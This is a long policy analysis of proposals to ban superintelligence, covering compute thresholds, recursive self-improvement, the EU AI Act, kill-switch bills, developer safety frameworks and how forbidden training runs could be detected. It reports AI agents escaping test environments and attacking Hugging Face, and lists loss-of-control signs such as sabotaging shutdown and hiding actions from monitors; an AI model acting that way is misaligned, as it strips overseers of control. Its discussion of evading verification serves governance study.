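A model counts as having one of these skills only if it can use it without meaningful human direction. The draft tries to stop developers from improving these skills but does not forbid models that have them. A developer who deliberately makes a model materially better at hacking would count as facilitating superintelligence. If the improvement was accidental, a court would presume there had been a substantial risk, but the prosecution would still have to show that the developer ignored that risk or unreasonably went ahead. The government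 would prescribe precautions, including filtering the training data and not rewarding the skills in training.

The draft would therefore freeze dangerous skills roughly where they are while other abilities improved. But skills overlap: a model that gets better at finding faults in programs also gets better at exploiting them, so freezing hacking skills could also mean freezing much of programming. The draft would require the government to deal with abilities that produce "transferable gains", but it doesn't specify how.

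The American bill is stricter because one listed trait is enough for a system to fall under it. Besides the ability to hack into computers, the list includes the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Almost any chatbot can deceive someone, for instance by writing a convincing scam email. The sponsors said in their release that current models can hack into computers and automate research. Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, which may be true of simple ones. For the strongest models, Reason's reading that the bill would outlaw them is more natural.

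### The limit that shrinks by itself

Training compute is the only one of the three kinds of definition with a numerical threshold. A developer can calculate before a training run whether it will exceed 10^25 operations, without guessing how capable the model will be.

The amount of computation used in training is a poor measure of what a model can do, though. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both are older models that anyone can download, and neither is close to superintelligence. The draft agreement would forbid training a replacement for either model, while the American pause would apply to neither.

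A higher compute limit misses stronger models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. S. 2938, which sets its threshold for an advanced system at 10^26, would have missed them. Kaplan does not say whether they exceeded 10^25, the threshold above which the Sanders bill would have paused them. He adds that public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. Outsiders cannot reliably work out the figure from a finished model, so a regulator would need the developer's records.

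According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in AI ability. They also make any fixed limit on computation less effective over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that continues, a result that takes C operations today will take C / 6^t operations after t years. A result that takes 10^26 operations today would therefore take 10^25 after log 10 / log 6, or about 1.3, years.

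| Years from now | Operations needed to match a 10^26 run of today | What a 10^25 run achieves, in today's operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^27 |

Two years into the American pause, a company that kept to the limit could train a model much more capable than any trained with 10^26 operations today. The pause might easily last that long, since it ends only when a government department is fully staffed and has written its rules.

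The draft agreement starts with a stricter limit, but the same arithmetic applies. The 10^26-operation result would fall below its 10^24 ban threshold after about 2.6 years and below its 10^22 monitoring threshold after about 5.1 years. A small group could then produce it without asking permission. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second in training, so 16 of them running at half that speed would finish 10^22 operations in about two weeks.

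These figures assume steady sixfold gains, which may not hold under a cap. Methods that help a huge run may help a small one less, and discovering them often takes large experiments that a cap would prevent. If a ban slowed the gains to 1.5 times a year, a tenfold fall would take 5.7 years instead of 1.3. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. Even so, they expect that models trained at their limit could be much more capable by the time an agreement took effect. If AI speeds up research, the limit could also become ineffective sooner than the table shows.

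A regulator could instead keep lowering the limit, and the draft agreement allows for changes. To hold ability steady despite sixfold yearly gains, it would have to cut a limit of 10^25 to about 5 × 10^22 within three years. Each cut would cover more universities and small companies that have no intention of building superintelligence.

The British draft requires the government to monitor who supplies and uses large amounts of computing power, but it sets no compute limit. It therefore has no number that could go out of date, but it also has nothing that automatically stops a very large training run.

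### AI that does AI research

In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. A ban would try to stop this process, which might lead to superintelligence, regardless of what the resulting system was like. Scher and colleagues fear that once AI can automate the research, the process could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

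Interest in such a ban grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. The day after the American bill appeared, AI Safety Connect, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society issued a civil society statement on limiting recursive self-improvement (RSI). In early November, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Casar posted "Ban RSI" the next day, according to Reason. He then proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would target only recursive self-improvement, and he thought some Republicans might support it.

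When asked how this would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. But the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. It forbids a system with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Casar's own descriptions are narrower. In the September press release, he described AI developing new AI "instead of humans", wording that would allow a model that only makes human researchers faster.

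That difference determines whether current practice would be legal. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Claude would almost certainly be illegal under the bill's wording. Reason concedes that people could dispute whether doubling the pace of progress counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. Claude would probably be legal under Casar's description as long as people still ran the research.

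The share of code that AI writes would be a poor threshold for a ban because, although companies can count it, it doesn't measure who directs the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its progress. An engineer who decides what to build and has a model write the code is doing much the same job as before. The engineer's role changes far more when the model chooses which experiment to run next.

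The British draft comes closer to drawing the line there. It forbids work toward AI that carries out AI research "to a substantial extent" and with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person specified or approved them before each material stage. This resembles a rule scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024, which allows AI to improve itself only with explicit human approval and help.

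Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, under human supervision. Under such a ban, this work would be legal only if the supervisors approved each design before Claude went ahead, rather than reviewing the results afterward. The 26 percent figure doesn't show which happened, and the answer may well differ between projects.

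The draft also covers work that nobody is worried about. Its list of research activities includes designing, training, testing or optimising AI systems "or their components", with no minimum size. For example, a student might run a program overnight to choose the best design for a small network that recognises birdsong. If the program adapts as it runs, it arguably influences the design without anyone approving each stage, and the draft's maximum sentence for this offence is life in prison.

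Large companies, meanwhile, might comply too easily. A researcher could approve fifty of a model's proposals in a morning without understanding any of them. The draft's definition of precursor skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its rule on automated research lacks this wording. Adding it would be a simple improvement, though an inspector would still have to judge whether someone had really thought about a proposal. Negotiators on autonomous weapons face the same problem with officers who approve targets.

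A more workable rule might require a named person to understand, approve and be accountable for the design of any training run above a certain amount of compute. This would not affect the student and would allow companies to use AI for coding. It would not stop AI from discovering better algorithms in thousands of small experiments, which may be where much of the acceleration comes from. Rules that did stop this would have to restrict research itself, as the draft agreement does, and would be far more intrusive.

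### Is an imprecise definition good enough?

Legislators regularly ban things that they cannot define exactly. British law forbids dangerous driving without listing every dangerous manoeuvre. The test is whether the driving fell far below what a competent and careful driver would do. American competition law has forbidden contracts "in restraint of trade" since 1890, and courts have spent more than a century working out what that covers. Clear cases can be recognised even when the exact boundary is uncertain, and racing through a school playground is clearly dangerous driving.

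Supporters of a ban can also cite the companies' stated intentions. Scher and colleagues point out that many AI laboratories openly aim to build systems that surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. A law can forbid the attempt without a perfect test of success. The British draft would forbid intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop superintelligence, and a company's own plans, investor presentations and internal goals could be evidence of that. Such a law would at least end open, well-funded efforts to build superintelligence, even if lawyers argued for years about borderline cases.

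If the definition is too broad, society loses some useful products but can amend the law later. If it is too narrow and the people who fear extinction are right, there may be no chance to amend it. This is a good reason to set the limit low, but a weaker reason to leave it vague, because a company that wants to obey still has to know what to avoid.

Courts clarify vague ordinary laws by deciding many cases, most of them about harm that has already happened and that society survived. A ban on superintelligence is different because it has to work before the first clear case. People whose work comes close to what the ban forbids would face very long prison sentences, and under the American bill recklessness would be enough for a conviction. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. A ban on every trait that "could lead to" superintelligence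 looks vulnerable to that challenge, although the list of six traits would help the government's case.

An imprecise definition does much less damage in a licensing system, because a regulator can look at a particular plan, ask about the doubtful parts and give an answer before training begins. The crime is then building without a licence, which is much easier to prove than building something superintelligent. The definition only has to be good enough to decide who must apply. A compute limit would work for that as long as someone keeps lowering it, because an unnecessary application only means some extra time and paperwork for a company. The American bill would create such a system with its charters, development plans and approvals. Its separate ban on precursor traits fits badly with that system, because a regulator who has to reject every model with the capacity to deceive could approve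 almost no models.

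## Which limits already bind governments and companies?

Companies in the European Union, the United States and Britain can legally build superintelligence or AI that can copy itself. The hard limits now in force mostly prohibit certain uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour. Developers of the most advanced models have some legal duties to manage risk, but their own promises to stop at a dangerous threshold have weakened since 2023.

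### The EU AI Act

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found the most binding prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may use AI for social scoring or build a face-recognition database by scraping pictures from the internet. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live face recognition in public only in narrow cases, such as a search for a kidnapping victim. Fines under the Act can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global turnover, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

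The Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European government could therefore buy an autonomous weapon without violating it.

The Act sets duties rather than prohibitions for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must test it by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks found, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The risks include AI acting outside human control. A company could still sell a model that can copy itself if the company managed the danger adequately.

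These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model itself, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of yearly turnover. An order to withdraw a model would work much like a ban on that model, but the Commission would first have to show that something was wrong with it.

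A voluntary code of practice goes slightly further, because its signatories commit not to proceed with a model while its risks are unacceptable. Each company largely decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable. Schwab and colleagues note that the code binds only its signatories, which include Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Does the Act cover an agent that escapes from a test?

The Commission's first major case concerns AI agents that escaped from test environments in summer 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. In October the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, asked both companies for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models' use. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called this an investigation, but on 4 December a spokesperson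 said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quotes that statement and also cites unnamed sources who say formal proceedings could begin in December or January.

The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers everything that happened. But a Commission official told Punto Informatico that, although the Commission will not apply the rules during a test, the Act becomes applicable if the model gets out and affects the EU market. The official said this happened when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could also amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal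 research.

The Act's wording offers support to both sides. The exemption does not cover tests "in real world conditions", and an attack on a real company took place in the real world. But the Act defines such a test as one run outside the laboratory to gather data, and an accident does not easily fit that definition. It may also matter whether a version of the model was already on sale. OpenAI had not released the model involved in its incident.

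The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the law better, since a duty to prevent loss of control would achieve little if it did not apply when a developer lost control. A court could still prefer the narrower reading, which would leave a gap in the Act's coverage between training and release, when a developer knows least about what its model can do. The companies might also object to fines for conduct in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

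### What twenty other jurisdictions prohibit

Schwab and colleagues examined whether existing national rules could provide content for an international agreement on red lines. They searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry publications between 8 June and 30 July 2026 and found 101 relevant instruments, including laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. They then classified each section that dealt with one of four subjects, such as prohibitions or incident reporting. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

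Eighteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision that prohibits something or requires monitoring for serious incidents, though Chile's is only in a bill. Nigeria and South Africa have none.

The researchers counted 127 prohibitions. Ninety forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability, and 13 forbid a harmful result, whatever caused it. About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. None defines the capability level at which it takes effect.

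Existing limits give the least coverage to the risks that could cause the most harm. Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. Most of the provisions on loss of control come from the United Arab Emirates, often in ethics documents that forbid AI to hurt or deceive people autonomously. The Australian state of New South Wales has a more specific assessment framework, which includes limits on self-replication and switches that can stop a system in real time. State agencies must follow it, but it governs only the systems they adopt, so it does not bind developers that don't sell to them.

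The researchers attribute the pattern to each country's existing laws. Legislators could extend criminal law or online-safety rules to AI-generated abuse imagery, for example, but they had no comparable law on machines that escape control. The counts are only a rough guide, because a statute with many sections adds more to the total than a shorter one that forbids the same things. The study also excludes defence, so it does not cover what governments have forbidden their armed forces to do.

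According to Schwab and colleagues, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention is the only binding treaty on AI. It does not address loss of control or AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction.

### Bills that would let a government stop a model

Several bills would impose limits short of a ban on superintelligence. Developers could still build powerful models, but a minister could order a shutdown in an emergency.

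Two such bills reached the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would create a broader system of safety plans, audits and incident reports that also includes emergency orders.

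| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order? | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Which systems? | Those that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earn at least $500 million a year | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| What triggers an order? | Certain signs of lost control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
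| Does it cover unreleased models? | Apparently not | Yes |
| Highest daily fine | $20 million | $10 million per violation |
| Status | In committee | In committee, with a rewrite under way |

Under the Kill Switch Act, signs of lost control include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, which is an early step in self-replication. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not a government official, would carry out the order, which might begin with limiting access or disabling one ability. Such an order could work well on a model in the company's own data centres but would do little about a copy already running on somebody else's computers.

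The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that an incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involves a system that the company offers to others. OpenAI's agents got out during a test of an unreleased model. American legislators therefore risk leaving the same gap in their law that lawyers say they have found in the European one.

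Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a more basic objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He warns that companies would treat the government's requirements as "a sort of false baseline of safety" and stop there instead of competing to do better. That can happen with any minimum standard, but the argument is weaker against this one because a developer that cannot switch off its own product is unlikely to be competing on safety already. Thierer also doubts that officials could act fast enough in a real cyberattack, and this objection is harder to answer.

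The FRONTIER Act covers a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release, so it could apply to an escape from a test, but only if the danger were very large. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a provisional order that expires after 45 days and a final one that expires after 90, unless the secretary makes a fresh finding. Developers could challenge an order in court. Licensed auditors would judge the largest developers' precautions by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a trade-off that a hard limit does not allow.

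The bill's compute threshold is also likely to miss some leading models. Most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below it, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The summary says that a new Commerce Department official could raise the threshold but mentions no power to lower it as algorithms improve.

Neither bill looks likely to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), but in late November no new text had been published. The delay concerns state law, because the original version would have barred states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. That would have affected existing laws in California,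 New York and Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan now wants stricter state laws to survive.

Both proposals could return in the new Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and Lieu will join the House leadership in January. President Trump could still veto a bill.

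In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a shutdown power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let ministers halt a runaway system before it damaged critical infrastructure, but only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. In a statement quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), it said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model at home would not prevent its development or misuse elsewhere. The power could still help protect British hospitals and power stations, even though it would not prevent development or misuse abroad.

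The government has since sought its own powers to investigate AI-related cyber incidents and prevent their recurrence, in an amendment tabled on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Another peer, Lionel Tarassenko, wants to give the UK AI Security Institute legal powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The institute now tests only what companies choose to submit. The House of Lords can pass amendments against the government's wishes, but the elected House of Commons can remove them, so the shutdown power is unlikely to become law without ministers' support.

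### What the developers have promised

The most specific limits on self-improvement and self-replication have come from the companies themselves. A typical safety policy names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold and lists the precautions the company must have in place when a model reaches that threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contained the clearest promise to stop. Its April 2025 version set a "critical" threshold for self-improvement, which a model would reach if it could fully automate AI research or make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements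 if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also had thresholds for automating AI research, but it relied mainly on tighter security and internal safety reviews rather than an unconditional stop. None of the three leading American developers has kept self-replication as a separate threshold. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, included a model's ability to rent hardware and run copies of itself on it, but the company dropped this in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have also downgraded self-replication, as described above.

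Anthropic made the largest change. In its original 2023 policy, it promised to pause training if a model's abilities got ahead of the company's safety measures. It abandoned that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. That argument has some force when several companies are close to the frontier, but every developer could make it, so it would also excuse each of them from ever stopping.

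The new approach had an early test on 10 November, when Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. The company can meet this threshold on either observed or expected acceleration. It based its judgement on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

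The company made that judgement itself, although METR had published its own estimate of the acceleration five days earlier, after examining internal evidence. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the speed-up. This outside scrutiny may have influenced the decision, but the public cannot fully check METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

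Anthropic has announced no pause since then. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause, but the same month he proposed legislation that would let a government block risky training runs and would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The 2023 policy would have required a company to stop if it crossed a major threshold without adequate safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic crossed a major threshold and asked for a law that would slow all developers. This is consistent with its view that stopping alone achieves little, but it means the threshold served only as a warning.

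Company policies have some legal force. California's 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and a company that violates its framework can face a fine. But a developer can change its commitments by publishing a revised framework with a justification.

### When a company's limit meets the state

Developers also limit what customers may do with their models. Anthropic's limits led to a confrontation with the US Defense Department in early 2026. The department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, though he did not rule them out permanently.

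On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law. Hegseth was still angry in July, according to the L.A. Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

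The phrase "any lawful purpose" mattered because American law does not forbid autonomous weapons. The department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it. Anthropic was therefore trying to prohibit by contract something the state had chosen to leave legal.

The department's supporters reasonably argue that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. A commander also cannot depend on software whose maker may object during an operation. These are reasons to buy from another company, but they don't justify treating a company that refuses a contract term like a potential saboteur. The department did have other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of Trump's order and said that the terms also ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct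 autonomous weapons independently. Anthropic could keep Claude out of such weapons only as long as it was willing to lose the business, and it had no say over how the department used another company's model.

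## Could a violation be detected?

A training run of 10^26 operations would be hard to hide at a single site, because it needs tens of thousands of specialised chips and enough electricity for a town. Smaller runs are much harder to find, and the hardware for the smallest run that the draft superintelligence agreement would forbid could fit into a few shipping containers. An illegal autonomous weapon can look exactly like a legal one, so detection would usually depend on investigators working out, after an attack, what had happened. Self-replication leaves so little trace that it might go unnoticed until someone finds a copy.

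### How large is a forbidden training run?

The number of chips a run needs is its total operations divided by what one chip can do in the time available. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft agreement, give Nvidia's H100 a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. Chips spend part of a run waiting for data, so this calculation uses 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 percent of the peak. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so a run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 40 megawatts.

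| Training run | H100 chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^24 operations (the draft agreement's ban) | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

The power figure is the least certain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of where detection fails, assumes about 1 kilowatt per chip, which would lower the figure from 40 megawatts to 29.

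A violator could also use fewer chips by training for longer. Spread over a year, the 10^26 run needs about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts. Lower-precision arithmetic, which Scher and colleagues assume in some of their estimates, gets about 10^15 useful operations a second out of the same H100, so the 100-day run needs only about 12,000 chips and 16 megawatts. Even at the original precision, a newer chip that did four times the work for twice the power would cut the 100-day run to about 7,200 chips and halve its electricity use.

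Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. At the sixfold yearly gain used earlier to show how compute limits erode, the power needed to match today's 10^26-operation run would fall from 40 megawatts to 10 in about nine months. At the threefold gain that Scher and colleagues use, the same drop would take about 15 months.

Finally, a developer could divide the run among ten sites, each with 2,900 chips and a 4-megawatt supply. Chips that train a model together must exchange a lot of data, so distance slows them down. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect better methods to let many data centres work as one. They warn that a government breaking a treaty would have a strong reason to use such methods, even if companies today find a single site cheaper.

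### What can outsiders see?

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but gives off 10 megawatts of heat, so it has a row of cooling towers or large chillers that would look odd on any other building of that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units.

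Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts. They rely on one satellite-image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. That is thin evidence for an exact limit, and intelligence agencies may well do better. Still, the 10^26 run in the table would draw four times as much power as the limit, while the 10^24 run would draw 25 times less.

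Electricity records can help investigators find large data centres, but not small ones. Data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. An investigator looking for constant loads of 10 megawatts would have to check between 335 and 1,325 known data centres worldwide, as well as cryptocurrency mines and some factories. A 100-kilowatt cluster would be lost among millions of ordinary business customers. Unlike satellite imagery, this method also requires utilities to hand over their records, which a cheating government could prevent.

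These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100s, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. A government might build underground or under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal an underwater site, which it says nobody had seriously investigated. Unusual construction could also expose a site, because few companies know how to do it and any of their employees might talk.

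### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 factories produce the most advanced chips, one company makes the lithography machines they need, and three make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how inspectors could compare the chips' identifiers with a declared inventory and use tamper-evident seals, as nuclear inspectors do. All of this is technically possible now, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

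Future chips might be able to prove their location by sending signed replies to servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would show that the chip was nearby. The weak point is the secret key the chip signs with, because anyone who extracted it could make a different device answer in the chip's place. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that secure versions were at least two years away.

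Existing chips are a bigger problem than new ones. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It had identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips, although it was looking just for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a million is about 35 times as many as the 100-day run needs.

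A government might spend billions of dollars on cheating, so Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to make violations far harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, rather than to achieve perfect tracking. A violator with 290 hidden chips instead of 29,000 would need 10,000 days, or 27 years, to finish a 10^26 run. Scher and Thiergart do not claim that any existing system meets this target.

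The draft superintelligence agreement would allow no more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. On 16 chips, the 10^26 run would take almost 500 years, which easily meets the target. A 10^24 run that takes 100 days on 290 chips would take about five years on 16, or about 18 times as long at the same precision. Less precise arithmetic would cut that to about two years. The limit is therefore much better at stopping today's large runs than the smallest runs the agreement would ban.

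### What is a known data centre doing?

Finding a data centre does not reveal whether its chips are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions: whether the owner did the work it declared, whether that work was allowed, whether the same chips did anything else, and whether the owner has other chips elsewhere. A clever violator would exploit whichever question inspectors are least able to answer.

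Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which should eventually be able to answer all four questions on its own. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.

| Layer | What it would catch | Does it exist today? | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Work that differs from the owner's declaration | Partly, but current versions are probably hackable | Models, code and data, if the protection fails |
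| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Not in the strongest form, which needs redesigned hardware | The traffic itself, which can include parts of a model |
| Sensors for power and heat, with reruns of declared work | Chip time that the declared work does not explain | Simple sensors do, but the analysis is unsolved | Little from the sensors, but reruns need the model, code and data |
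| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that a willing insider knows about | Yes, and they could start quickly | Whatever staff know, unless the rules limit what they may report |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and slips | Yes | The same |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Yes | Anything an agency manages to obtain |

Features built into chips would reveal the most. A chip could keep a signed log of which model it trained and on what data. Confidential computing, which Nvidia and others already offer in some form, could let an agreed program examine the encrypted details and release only a verdict, such as "pass" or "fail". But Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Hardware flaws often can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million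 H100s would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid that expense because inspectors can attach some to existing chips. In one method, the owner declares a training run and the inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of it on a computer that both sides trust. If the results match, the inspectors use power readings to estimate the data centre's total work and check that the declared runs account for it. However, sensors leave a margin of error. If inspectors could not explain 10 percent of the activity in a data centre with 29,000 chips, the owner could hide a training run of 10^25 operations there in 100 days.

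Researchers are also working on simpler devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that passes between a cluster and the outside world at its main connection, so that inspectors do not have to monitor every chip. This would provide evidence about known clusters but would not help to find hidden ones. Scher and Thiergart favour slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to other groups, enough to send text to users but not to take part efficiently in a large training run.

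The three layers that depend on people are the only ones that governments could rely on soon. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that a government can vet and watch the few people it lets into a secret project, and that automation will reduce the number it needs. Since they wrote, AI has taken over much of the coding and some of the research at leading companies, so this layer is probably already weaker than those contributor counts suggest. Builders and maintenance workers would still know that a data centre exists, even if they did not know what it was doing.

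### The inspections in the draft superintelligence agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines most of these methods. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Factories would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track their output.

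Before a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer would have to let inspectors examine all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the site.

Owners of declared data centres would also accept continuous checks, such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements. If the checks did not give enough assurance, the owners would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This shutdown requirement is probably the most useful provision in the draft, because it doesn't depend on technology that nobody has built yet. It also gives owners a reason to help develop better checks.

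The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites elsewhere. The host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and in the meantime officials from other countries could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have to consent to an inspection, so either could veto one on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but other countries still wouldn't know what was inside.

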